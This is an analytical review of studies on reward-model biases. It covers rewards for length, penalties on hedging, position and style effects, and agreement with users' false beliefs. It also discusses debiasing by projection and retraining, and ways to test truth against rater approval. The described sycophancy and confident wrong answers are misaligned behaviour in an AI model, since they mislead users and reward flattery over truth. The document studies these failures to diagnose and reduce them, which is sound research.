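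All five reward models in Fein and colleagues' study tended to give higher rewards to longer answers across the ordinary answers in RewardBench 2, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.61. Four of them had penalised long solutions in the controlled test, where the answer stayed the same. This is likely because longer answers in ordinary data are often better, in which case some of the reward for length reflects real information about quality.

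Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate length from information, using GPT-4 as the judge. When they tripled an answer's length by repeating it, which added no information, GPT-4 usually preferred the original. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. A scalar reward model may behave differently from a language model acting as a judge, but the experiment shows how a preference for long answers can exist without a preference for length itself. Fein and colleagues accordingly ask only that length not make a wrong answer beat a right one, rather than that a reward model ignore length altogether.

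Penalising length indiscriminately can make a chatbot less accurate and more confident. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, researchers trained a small chatbot to maximise Skywork-Llama-8B's score minus a penalty for every token. At the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, but accuracy on trivia questions fell from 56% to 41% and average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence at their original levels. Confidence may have risen because hedges take up words, so a length penalty also discourages them.

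### Hedging

Fein and colleagues wrote right and wrong answers both as flat statements and with the hedge from the Canberra example. They argue that a reward model capable of answering the question should rank the four versions as follows:

r(right) ≥ r(right, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong).

Under the final inequality, a confident mistake is worse than a hesitant one. This is a sensible standard for a good answer, but it goes beyond estimating correctness, since Sydney is equally wrong either way. One could even defend a penalty for hedging on questions the reward model can't answer, because a hesitant writer is more likely to be mistaken. The middle inequality is much harder to dispute, because hesitation doesn't make Canberra a worse answer than Sydney.

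The reward models often violated it. When the right answer was hedged and the wrong one wasn't, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On the mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B chose the hedged right answer only 26.5% of the time. The penalty also depended little on whether the reward model could answer the question. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the unhedged version of the right answer in 99.7% of cases where it had ranked that answer correctly and 98.6% of cases where it hadn't.

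The models also generally preferred unhedged wrong answers to hedged ones, although AllenAI's did the opposite on PlausibleQA. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) had earlier reported a similar result with numerical confidence scores. When high or low scores were attached to otherwise identical answers, reward models favoured the high scores whether the answer was good or bad.

### Position and style

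An answer's position is a purely formal feature. In one version of the test, Fein and colleagues moved the right option between A, B, C and D. In another, they listed the options in a sentence within the question and put the right one either first or last, which left the answer itself unchanged. DeBERTa favoured the last option, and the four newer models favoured the first. On the mathematics questions, accuracy differed between first and last place by 37 points for DeBERTa and 24 for Skywork-Llama-8B, but Skywork-Llama-8B had no gap on BigBench.

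For style, they measured how closely an answer resembled the writing of a particular language model, m. They took the log-probability that m assigns to the answer, divided it by the answer's length in bytes to get s_m, and subtracted the median of the same figure for nine other models:

Δs_m = s_m − median of s over the other models.

A high value means the text is more typical of m than of the others. Across 4,800 answers, this measure correlated weakly with the reward, with an average absolute correlation of about 0.1. However, all five reward models favoured text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. This test is weaker evidence than the other tests because it doesn't hold correctness fixed, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct may write better answers than some of the older models in the comparison.

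### Removing a direction

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove the biases from inside the reward models, by subtracting the directions of linear probes for length, hedging and position from the final hidden state. This is called null-space projection. With several probes p₁ to p_K, the new hidden state is

h_null = h − α Σₖ (pₖ·h) pₖ.

α sets how strongly the formula removes the directions, and α = 1 removes them completely. The researchers first make the probes perpendicular to each other so that the formula doesn't subtract any shared part twice.

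Some of this method's success follows from the algebra. A difference-of-means probe points from one group's average to the other's, so removing the hedging direction makes the average hidden states of hedged and flat answers identical. If the reward head is linear, the hedge's average effect on the reward must also become zero, at least for the examples used to build the probe. On new questions, the average loss of accuracy from hedging fell from 22.6 points to about zero.

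The algebra doesn't determine how the remaining preference varies from question to question. After the removal, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred the flat version of the right answer on MMLU 65% of the time when it had ranked that answer correctly, but only 34% of the time when it hadn't. The other reward models showed the same pattern overall, with a few exceptions on the mathematics questions. So in addition to a general bias against hedging, the models had a preference that depended on whether they had ranked the right answer correctly.

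The projection may have uncovered only the reward model's evaluation of the content, which may or may not be an estimate of truth. If the model predicts that raters will reject an answer, a hedge might make the answer less objectionable, and this would produce the same pattern. The result shows that the penalty for hedging can be separated from the evaluation of the content, but it doesn't show what that evaluation tracks.

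In a related test, Fein and colleagues attached the words "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the right answer and recorded which label earned the highest reward. They then calculated the rank correlation between that label and whether the reward model had ranked the right answer first. A well-calibrated model should give the high-confidence label the highest reward on the questions it gets right. Removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B.

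The same removal at full strength lowered the correlation for the two Llama-based models, from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork's and from 0.27 to 0.10 for AllenAI's. At half strength, the correlation rose slightly for both. Their confidence directions seem to have contained useful information as well as the bias, so removing a direction completely can make a reward model worse at what the removal was meant to improve.

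Removing the length direction helped show how well each model performed without the length bias. DeBERTa's accuracy on long solutions fell from 84% to 47%, which suggests that length had accounted for nearly all its apparent success. AllenAI's rose from 56% to 76%. Removing length, position and hedging together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 by only 0.8 points, from 70.1% to 69.3%, so most of the models' ability to rank answers didn't depend on those biases.

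### Agreement with a wrong user

To test for a bias toward agreeing with the user, Fein and colleagues added a remark such as "I think the answer is Sydney" to the question. They used only questions on which each reward model ranked the right answer first without the remark. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models gave that answer the highest reward in 24% to 63% of cases.

DeBERTa's 63% probably overstates its sycophancy. It favored the user's suggestion about as often when the suggestion was right (60%), and many of its correct rankings without the remark may have been due to chance. AllenAI's model is more troubling because it ranked answers much better without the remark but still followed 58% of the wrong suggestions, and 76% of those on the mathematics questions.

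These tests use very short answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia used longer ones. They sampled 64 answers that agreed with a user's misconception and 64 that corrected it, then compared the average rewards. For a substantial share of prompts, public reward models gave the agreeing answers the higher average. This test is closer to how developers use reward models, but the two sets of answers can differ in much more than agreement, so it is less useful for isolating the cause of a difference in reward.

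Null-space projection didn't work well on agreement. On BigBench, it reduced the rate at which Skywork-Qwen-8B accepted wrong suggestions from 37% to 16%. But on questions the model had originally got wrong, it also reduced the rate at which the model accepted right suggestions, from 57% to 17%. For AllenAI's model on the mathematics questions, the projection made both rates worse, raising acceptance of wrong suggestions from 76% to 89% and lowering acceptance of right ones from 96% to 28%.

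Fein and colleagues ran a further test that may explain why. They trained linear classifiers on the reward models' activations to distinguish agreement with a right user from agreement with a wrong one. They scored the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.77, while classifiers for length scored 0.84 to 1.00. Skywork-Qwen-8B had the highest score and followed wrong suggestions least often, and DeBERTa was worst on both measures. However, five models are too few to establish a relationship.

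### Is the user's opinion evidence?

This behaviour has a reasonable defence. People who offer an answer are often right, so an estimator of correctness should give their opinion some weight. Fein and colleagues deliberately used incorrect suggestions, and it seems unfair to fault an estimator for using evidence that is usually reliable.

Bayes' rule gives the amount of trust that would be reasonable. Suppose there are two options, and the model is 80% sure of A, which means odds of 4 to 1. A user who is right 60% of the time says B. Such a user would say B 40% of the time if A were true and 60% of the time if B were true, so the new odds are

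4 × (0.4 / 0.6) ≈ 2.67.

This is a probability of about 73%, so the model should become less confident but keep its answer. It should change its answer only if the user is right more than 80% of the time. The same threshold applies with four options if the model considers the other three equally likely and mistaken users are equally likely to choose any wrong option.

If the reward difference is the log-odds that A is correct, it should fall from 1.39 to 0.98. The shift is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, however large the original difference was. A suggestion from this user should therefore reverse the ranking only when the model's original probability that A is correct was below 60%.

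Fein and colleagues' filter checks which answer the model ranked first but not by how much. A model that was only 55% sure of the right answer would pass, and could then reasonably switch to the user's answer, so some of the agreement they found may be legitimate. It would be hard to justify all of it this way, though, because the confidence of AllenAI's model would have to have been lower than the user's reliability on three-quarters of the mathematics questions it had ranked correctly.

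In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) propose a control that could help separate sycophancy from a response to evidence. They ask a language model for a probability with no opinion in the prompt, with an opinion from an unnamed third party, and with the same opinion from the user. If the model treats the opinion as evidence, its probability should shift in both of the last two conditions, so any extra shift towards the user's opinion is a better measure of sycophancy than the total shift. They found this extra shift in several language models on tasks such as predicting how a conversation will end.

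Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, provide stronger support for the defence. They gave four recent chatbots factual questions with a wrong suggestion, and varied who made it. The chatbots followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better record of accuracy, and they followed credible outside sources more often than the user. Telling a chatbot that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference. But an unsupported claim still swayed the chatbots more when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

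Shapira, Cheng and Orgad also ran into much the same problem as Fein and colleagues when they tried to remove the agreement. Setting 1,000 weights to zero in each of two small language models made them less sycophantic and left their general abilities largely intact. But it also made them less willing to accept corrections from reliable sources, even though the researchers hadn't used such corrections to choose the weights.

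These experiments involved chatbots, so they don't show that reward models weigh evidence the same way. But they make it more plausible that mistaken and useful agreement come from the same mechanism, and that the error is giving the user's opinion too much weight. Someone could test this directly in a reward model by stating the user's accuracy in the prompt and checking whether the reward difference shifts by the amount Bayes' rule requires.

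### Approval, shortcuts and the size of a bias

The hedging results are the strongest evidence here against the idea that the reward depends only on correctness. A reward model can rank Canberra above Sydney, then reverse the order when the Canberra answer sounds hesitant. A lack of knowledge can't explain this mistake, since the model ranked the answers correctly before the hedging was added. The reward could still be a flawed estimate of correctness, because that interpretation allows for correctable errors and is compatible with the projection results for length and hedging.

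They are also compatible with the approval and shortcut readings. Raters may dislike hesitant answers, or hesitant answers may have lost in training only because they were more often wrong. To tell these two readings apart, we need to know how raters would judge the same pairs.

Skywork-Llama-8B almost always gave a right answer a higher reward when it was stated without a hedge, but this doesn't mean the model predicts that almost all raters would prefer the unhedged version. The win rate ignores the size of the difference in reward. If a hedge lowered the reward by 0.1 on every question, the unhedged answer would win every comparison, yet the model would be predicting that only 52.5% of raters would choose it.

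*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* gives a real example of such a small difference. FsfairX scored a well-formatted but false explanation of autumn leaves at −3.0312 and a plain, correct one at −3.0468, which amounts to a prediction that 50.4% of raters would choose the false explanation. It is fair to count this as a preference for the false answer, but not as a strong one.

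The reversal of length bias between older and newer models doesn't distinguish between the two explanations either, because the models learned from different labels and each could be predicting its own raters' approval. Position bias is perhaps the best candidate for a shortcut, since a rater checking whether the answer is 42 has no obvious reason to care where 42 appeared in the question. A hurried rater might favour the first option that looks right, though.

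## Comparing the model's biases with the raters' own

A reward model that predicts approval accurately should be exactly as biased as its raters. Fein and colleagues found that reward models gave a user's wrong suggestion the highest reward in 24% to 63% of cases. That is too often for a predictor of approval only if the raters would choose the same answer less often. Researchers could test this by showing people the same pairs of answers and comparing their choices with the models'.

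Comparing win rates can be misleading. Suppose that on every pair, 60% of raters prefer the longer answer. An accurate reward model will then pick the longer answer every time, but if researchers ask three raters about each pair and take the majority, the longer answer will win only about 65% of the time. The reward model will look far more biased than the raters and contradict the majority on about 35% of pairs, even though it correctly predicts which answer most raters prefer.

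### Adding one feature at a time

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues made this comparison for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. They used 100 questions for each feature and made the pairs of answers with GPT-4o, following Reber and colleagues' method of rewriting each answer twice. The questions for length, lists and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers. Most of the questions for vagueness were research questions about language processing.

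The researchers produced sycophantic answers by asking GPT-4o to validate the user's perspective and mirror their language in reply to opinionated questions such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" This tests an agreeable tone more than agreement with a false belief. They produced vague answers by having GPT-4o replace a few specific claims with many broad ones. Vagueness is therefore not purely a surface feature, because the change affects how much the reader learns from the answer.

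The four reward models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters. Two came from Google's Gemma 2 family and two from Meta's Llama 3 family, and all had learned from the Skywork collection of preference pairs. For each pair i, let Δrᵢ be the reward of the answer with more of the feature minus the reward of the plainer one. Let Hᵢ be 1 if most of the three human judges preferred the answer with more of the feature, and 0 otherwise. Writing 1[Δrᵢ > 0] for a quantity that is 1 when the reward difference is positive and 0 when it isn't, the two measures are

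skew = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[Δrᵢ > 0],

miscalibration = (1/N) Σᵢ |1[Δrᵢ > 0] − Hᵢ|.

Skew is how often the reward model picks the answer with the feature, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with the majority of human judges. As written, the miscalibration formula counts a tie among the judges as a vote for the answer without the feature, which may make the judges look slightly less biased than they were. Between 2 and 15 pairs per feature ended in a tie or a three-way split.

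| Feature added | Reward models picked it | Human majority picked it | All three judges agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| List formatting | 89.5% | About the same | 42% |
| Agreeable tone | Slightly below the human rate | About 50% | 22% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | 16% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | 32% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower | 57% |

Across the five features, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the amount of each feature with the choices made by people and by a strong reward model. On average, people mildly disliked the features (a correlation of −0.12), while the reward model favored them (+0.36).

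The last column of the table, calculated from the agreement rates in the paper, is a reason for caution. Three people voting by coin toss would all agree 25% of the time, or slightly less if some of them called a tie. The judges agreed no more often than that on length and agreeable tone, so their majority verdict on any particular pair was close to arbitrary, and no reward model could have matched it reliably. For agreeable tone, the reward models and the judges disagreed on 40.6% of pairs despite having similar overall rates. Two people tossing coins would disagree on 50%, so much of that disagreement may be noise in the judges' votes.

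Noise is a poor explanation for the difference over length, though. An accurate reward model could favour the longer answer on 60% of pairs while the human majority favoured it on 34% only if people slightly preferred the longer answer on most pairs and strongly preferred the shorter one on the rest. In that case the judges would have been unanimous fairly often, but they rarely were.

The reward models' bias matches the judges' most clearly on list formatting. If the reward models and the judges had each picked the list 89.5% of the time, independently of each other, they would have disagreed on about 19% of pairs. They disagreed on only 12.6%, which suggests the reward models could partly predict which lists the judges would dislike.

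### Who labelled the training data

The judges were different people from the raters who had supplied the training labels. For four features, they were US and UK workers on Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants for studies. For vagueness, where the questions required expertise, they were three of the paper's authors.

Most of the training labels weren't human either, although the paper describes them that way. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) list the source of every part of the collection in *Skywork-Reward*. ArmoRM, another reward model, labelled 59,539 of the 81,973 pairs by scoring five answers to each prompt. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. GPT-4 labelled another 8,504 pairs, and the remaining 13,930, or 17%, are listed as human-labelled. The four reward models were trained on a later version without about 5,000 of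 the ArmoRM pairs, which raises the human share only to about 18%.

Even that figure overstates how much of the data reflects what people found helpful. For 6,709 of the human-labelled pairs, Liu and colleagues applied a rule to existing safety labels that refusing wins if the prompt is harmful and complying wins if it is harmless. The other 7,221 pairs came from people's ratings of how helpful each answer was, so only about 9% of the original collection records which of two answers people found more helpful.

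The mismatch is good evidence that these reward models do not predict the approval of ordinary people, which matters to anyone who uses them as a stand-in for human judgement. But the claim that reward models predict rater approval is about the raters who supplied the labels, and here those were mostly software. If ArmoRM favours jargon, a reward model that copied it perfectly would too, and Prolific workers' opinions would not affect whether the copy was accurate.

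AI raters can favor different answers than people do. Bharadwaj and colleagues also gave their pairs to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which picked the more agreeable answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. ArmoRM is openly available, so someone could run it on the same pairs, which would be a much fairer test of the approval reading.

### Retraining against the features

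Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to remove the biases with counterfactual data augmentation. They took Skywork pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and asked GPT-4o to add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward models further on these pairs, with the original chosen answer still marked as preferred. Each feature needed only 500 to 1,000 such pairs.

Average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the reward models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench barely changed. Most of the improvement was on vagueness, where disagreement fell by 22.8 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1, while disagreement on length fell by only 3.4 points.

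Disagreement rose for the two features on which the reward models had already been close to people, from 12.6% to 17.3% for list formatting and from 40.6% to 44.4% for agreeable tone. With so few pairs, both increases could be due to chance, as could the decrease for length. The 95% interval for list formatting runs from a fall of 5.4 points to a rise of 14.9.

We would still expect a rise if the reward models had been predicting how much people like lists. In the new pairs, the list is always in the losing answer, so training on them makes a reward model score lists lower whether or not people like them. The share of pairs on which the models picked the list had matched the human rate, but it then fell by about 10 points.

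The retraining is weaker evidence about where the other biases came from. A network could probably unlearn a preference copied from its raters as easily as it could unlearn a shortcut, since the new labels contradict both.

### Deriving the bias from the raters' preferences

Shapira and colleagues start from the raters and work out what reward must follow. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and sort the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the mistake. A mixed pair has one of each. The mixed-pair bias statistic is the raters' average log-odds of choosing agreement:

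B = average over mixed pairs of log [P(agreeing answer chosen) / P(correcting answer chosen)].

If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' preferences exactly, each of these log-odds equals the agreeing answer's reward minus the correcting answer's. Averaging over all mixed pairs gives

B = mean reward of agreeing answers − mean reward of correcting answers.

The reward model therefore favours agreement on average exactly when B is positive. Weak optimisation then makes agreement with the false belief more common.

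B can be negative even if raters usually choose agreement, so we could predict the wrong direction from a survey that reported only how often agreement wins. Suppose that nine out of ten agreeing answers beat any correction 60% of the time, and the tenth is so absurd that it wins only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of mixed pairs overall. But the log-odds are 0.41 for the ordinary answers and −4.60 for the absurd one, so B is about −0.09, and agreement gets the lower average reward.

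When the raters' preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model, B and the difference in mean reward can have opposite signs, but Shapira and colleagues prove that this can't happen if B is large enough. If all the true and predicted vote shares on mixed pairs lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the best-fitting reward model's predicted shares are off by ε on average, then the difference in mean reward is at least B − ε/(δ(1 − δ)). For example, if the shares lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is 2 percentage points, agreement gets a higher mean reward whenever B is above 0.22.

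They conclude that sycophancy comes from the preferences themselves, not from a failure to model them. This is a clear statement of the approval reading, but their experiment tests only half of it. They compared agreeing and correcting answers using three public reward models trained on human comparisons rather than AI labels. Agreeing answers earned the higher average reward on 30% to 40% of prompts. The proportion was similar for all three models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

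Shapira and colleagues measured the reward but did not ask raters to compare the answers, so the value of B for these prompts is unknown. A shortcut could produce the same pattern, and so could an estimator of correctness that could not reliably judge a third of the questions. The researchers acknowledge that style may account for part of the difference and that they did not control for length or sentiment. To get the agreeing answers, they instructed a chatbot not to acknowledge that the user could be wrong, which probably made those answers sound more certain.

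Shapira and colleagues also divided the prompts by whether agreement or correction had earned the higher average reward, then applied best-of-N to fresh answers from a different chatbot. As N grew, sycophantic answers became more common on the prompts where agreement had earned more, and less common on the others. The difference in reward therefore predicted the effect of optimisation, even on another chatbot's answers. It would have done so whatever its cause, so this result doesn't help to choose between the readings.

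### What human raters reward

For evidence about the raters, Shapira and colleagues cite an older study. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, worked at a time when Claude 2 and GPT-4 were leading chatbots. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human comparisons, in terms of 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. They then fitted

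P(A chosen over B) = σ(Σᵢ αᵢφᵢ),

where φᵢ is +1 if A has more of feature i, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they are equal. This is a Bradley–Terry reward model with only 23 inputs, and the weights αᵢ are each feature's contribution to the difference in reward. It predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters that had learned from the same data.

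Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of which response the raters chose, though they also rewarded truthfulness. No feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points when the others stayed the same. A shift from 50% to 56% corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.24, so these raters mildly preferred agreement, and an accurate reward model should have reproduced that preference.

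Sharma and colleagues also showed the same answers to people and to the reward model behind Claude 2, a comparison missing from Shapira and colleagues' experiment. For each of 266 misconceptions, they compared a persuasive answer that agreed with the user against a correction. The reward model preferred the persuasive answer to a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. When the correction explained the mistake, the reward model usually preferred it, but still chose the persuasive answer for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. Crowdworkers who couldn't look anything up also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

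The reward model and the people both became less reliable on the same kind of question, as the approval reading predicts. But the comparison is a little unfair to the reward model, because the researchers had picked each persuasive answer from 4,096 attempts using a similar reward model, a method that favours answers reward models overrate. The Claude 2 reward model had also learned from AI labels on harmlessness, so people weren't its only raters.

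In a related experiment, the same reward model became less sycophantic when the researchers put a request for truthful answers at the start of the conversation. A model that estimates correctness should favor truthful answers without such a request. The change would make sense if the model predicts approval, because a user who asks for the truth is more likely to approve of it.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured the raters' own preference for validation more recently and on a larger scale. They used a language model to grade, on a seven-step scale, how much each answer validated the user's claim, and to judge separately whether the claim deserved validation. In HH-RLHF, the preferred answer was more validating in 35.5% of comparisons and less validating in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena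 and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a collection of comparisons from five countries.

Excluding ties, the more validating answer won about 59% of comparisons in the first two collections and 52% in the third, or about 0.36 and 0.10 in log-odds. These figures are roughly comparable to B, though they cover all kinds of claims and don't hold the rest of the answer fixed. With a steady advantage of 0.36, agreement would win wherever raters would otherwise favour the truth by less than 59 to 41. A mild preference for agreement could therefore produce a positive B on many prompts where raters struggle to recognise the right answer.

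Much of the preference was appropriate, because the gaps were often largest where the user's claim was valid. On mistaken claims about moral and interpersonal matters, the preference for validation was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters reward agreement more when they wrote the prompt themselves, since they may share its mistake. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, so the result on moral claims fits the conjecture, but the overall gaps do not. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train reward models on the three collections, so their study does not show whether the rewards would reproduce these differences.

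### Biases from the pretrained model

A reward model can also have biases that did not come from its raters. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The ten included all four models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested. More common words tended to get higher rewards, and for several models this remained true after the researchers controlled for how positive the word was. Raters have little apparent reason to approve of a word for being common, but a language model's original training is an obvious source of that preference.

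They also compared the reward models with 12,515 users of EloEverything, a website where people choose which of two things they rank higher. They measured agreement by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It averaged 0.29 between people and reward models and 0.55 between reward models. Ignoring ties, reward models ordered about 65% of pairs the same way people did and about 78% the same way another reward model did. EloEverything's users are self-selected and supplied none of the training labels, so this comparison too is with people other than the raters.

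One discrepancy looks very much like a shortcut. People ranked "Black people" around 200th among more than 7,000 items, while the reward models ranked them around 6,600th on average. Christian and colleagues suggest that the names of identity groups appear disproportionately often in the unsafe answers that raters reject. If so, the raters rejected those answers because they were abusive, and the reward models learned to give lower scores to the group names that appeared in them.

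In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of the starting model by training one reward model from Llama 3.2 and another from Gemma 2, using the same comparisons and settings. The Llama version ranked words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", relatively highly, while the Gemma version favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The original language models already leaned the same way in the probabilities they gave these words. These rankings have no correct answer for the reward to estimate, and two different rankings can't both accurately predict the same raters' approval.

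More labels reduced the difference, as the approval reading predicts. The two models became close only after roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. With the 77,000 pairs in the Skywork data, the difference stopped shrinking about a third of the way through training and never disappeared. Reward models built on a third language model, Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000 comparisons.

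The difference was also large in a pair of reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training method is designed to preserve some of the original language model's abilities, and it may have preserved its preferences too. Two of the four models in Bharadwaj and colleagues' test were of this kind, so they had learned from many other raters before they were trained on the Skywork labels.

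### Which reading fits each feature

The results on list formatting support the approval reading. The reward models scored lists higher about as often as people preferred them, and mostly on the same pairs. The training raters seem to have liked lists too: in a sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs, when only one answer had a list, it was labelled the better answer 65.5% of the time. A pure estimate of correctness should not favour lists. However, a crude rule that lists are good could have produced most of these results, so a useful next test would be whether the models still score lists higher in something like a condolence letter, where people would presumably find a list inappropriate.

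For length, the comparison favours the shortcut reading. People leaned towards the shorter answer, while the reward models leaned towards the longer one. The AI raters don't obviously explain this, because length had about the same correlation with the Skywork labels as with the human judges' choices. But in ordinary data, longer answers also differ from shorter ones in many other ways, so the labels might still favour length in a way the simple correlation hides.

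Vagueness shows the same pattern, and the judges agreed with each other much more often. It also counts against the correctness reading, because a vaguer answer gives a reader less to check. But all the judges co-wrote the paper, and we don't know what ArmoRM would have chosen.

Jargon is harder to classify. When only one answer in the Skywork sample contained jargon, the label favoured it 54.4% of the time. The reward models picked the answer with more jargon on 47.5% of the rewritten pairs, which is much closer to their training labels than to the human judges' 20.9%. The models may have predicted their AI raters accurately, or learned that jargon tended to accompany better answers. Running ArmoRM on the rewritten pairs would help decide between these explanations.

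For an agreeable tone, the similar overall rates weakly favour the approval reading, but the judges were too inconsistent to support much more. For agreement with false beliefs, the approval reading is plausible for reward models that learned from human labels. Raters in two of the three large collections mildly preferred validation, and Claude 2's reward model became less reliable on the same kind of misconceptions as people did. To establish that the preference is the right size, researchers would need to show Shapira and colleagues' answers to the raters who supplied the labels and compare B with the difference in reward for each prompt.

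## Testing answers on which raters are wrong

Conflict cases are the strongest behavioural test of the correctness and approval readings, because the two readings predict opposite choices only in those cases. An ordinary benchmark is a poor substitute because, if 5% of its pairs are conflict cases, a model that tracks correctness and one that tracks rater approval will make the same choices on the other 95%. But conflict cases are rare and easy to mislabel.

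### Sorting answers by truth and approval

The test needs several answers to each question. Researchers first establish which answers are correct without consulting the raters. They can use an answer key, run a program against a set of tests, or give experts as long as they need to check the answers. They then ask people like those who labelled the training data which answers they approve of, giving them the same time and tools the labellers had.

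This sorts the answers into four groups. With hurried raters, a confident explanation that Australia's capital is Canberra might be true and approved, and the hesitant Canberra answer true but not approved. The polished Sydney answer might be false but approved, and "Perth, I guess" false and not approved. Suppose a reward model gives the four groups these average rewards, which are invented for illustration:

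| | Raters approve | Raters do not approve |
|---|---|---|
| True | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| False | 1.5 | 0.0 |

The effect of truth is the average difference between true and false answers when approval stays the same, and the effect of approval is the average difference between approved and unapproved answers when truth stays the same:

truth = ½ [(2.0 − 1.5) + (0.4 − 0.0)] = 0.45,

approval = ½ [(2.0 − 0.4) + (1.5 − 0.0)] = 1.55.

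This reward model responds more than three times as strongly to approval as to truth. When the two conflict, it scores 1.1 points higher for a falsehood raters approve of than for a truth they don't, which amounts to predicting that 75% of raters will choose the falsehood.

Comparing true answers with false ones would have hidden this. Suppose 45% of the answers are true and approved, 5% true but not approved, 10% false but approved, and 40% false and not approved. True answers then have an average reward of 1.84 and false ones 0.30. Most of this 1.54 difference arises because raters usually approve of true answers, so it makes the model look more sensitive to truth than it is.

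Rewards for different prompts may not share a zero point, so each prompt should ideally have answers of all four kinds. The answer key must also be unusually accurate. If 5% of items are real conflict cases and the key is wrong on 2% of all items, more than a quarter of the apparent conflict cases will come from errors in the key.

Noise in the approval labels can also put answers in the wrong group. An answer that 70% of raters approve of will still lose a majority vote among three raters about 22% of the time, so the "true but not approved" group will include some answers that most raters like. This makes approval look less important than it is and can make truth look more important. Researchers can reduce this problem by using one set of raters to choose the conflict cases and another to measure approval.

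Sorting answers into approved and unapproved also discards information. If 90% of raters approve of the typical answer in the top-left group and 70% approve of the typical one below it, even a perfect predictor of approval should score the first higher. It is therefore better to use the share p of raters who choose answer A over answer B, and fit

r(A) − r(B) = a · log[p / (1 − p)] + t · (T_A − T_B),

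where T is 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one. The approval reading predicts that a is 1 and t is 0, and the correctness reading predicts a large t and an a near 0. To test the shortcut reading, the set should also include answers whose surface features and popularity point in different directions, such as a long, rambling answer that raters dislike.

A reward model might also fail on conflict cases because it lacks the information needed to identify the right answer. The previous section's comparison between persuasive misconceptions and corrections had this weakness, since the reward model may have lacked that information for the hardest misconceptions.

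### GENIES and imitation of human error

Clymer, Baker and colleagues made an early attempt to address this in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)* (2023). They used Meta's LLaMA models, which are now far behind the best available, so their figures are mainly of historical interest.

Researchers trained a reward model on one kind of task, tested it on another, and repeated this for 69 combinations, which they called distribution shifts. Each example paired a response that followed an instruction with one that didn't. Most datasets were at least partly generated by ChatGPT. A student who checked samples from seven datasets agreed with the labels 93.8% of the time.

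Some shifts only moved the model to a very different task, and it often did well. LLaMA-30B, trained only to judge Python programs, chose the right answer to 84% of questions about US history, according to the paper's introduction (a later caption gives 90%). After training on easy pattern puzzles, it scored 75% on much harder ones. These results might suggest that the model had learned a general idea of correctness.

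Other shifts tested for particular failures. Some used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer that people often give. Others offered the responder $100 to disobey an instruction, or asked for a wrong answer. The model trained on Python programs scored 59% on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about popular misconceptions, and 42% when the instruction asked for a wrong answer. A model trained on pattern puzzles scored 13% on one set of tempting puzzles, where chance was 50%, but 94% on one test of sycophancy.

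Clymer and colleagues also tested the network after training it on the test task itself, using at most 650 examples. It then scored between 94% and 100% on the four tests just mentioned. Its earlier failures were therefore probably not due to a lack of ability, although the extra training may have taught it something new.

Many of the mistakes resembled those of a very simple rule, which picks whichever response the original language model found more predictable. For a response of n tokens, the rule computes the average log-probability

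L = (1/n) Σᵢ log P(tokenᵢ | prompt and earlier tokens)

and chooses the response with the higher value. Across the shifts, the reward model agreed with this rule on 70% of examples but was right on only 66%.

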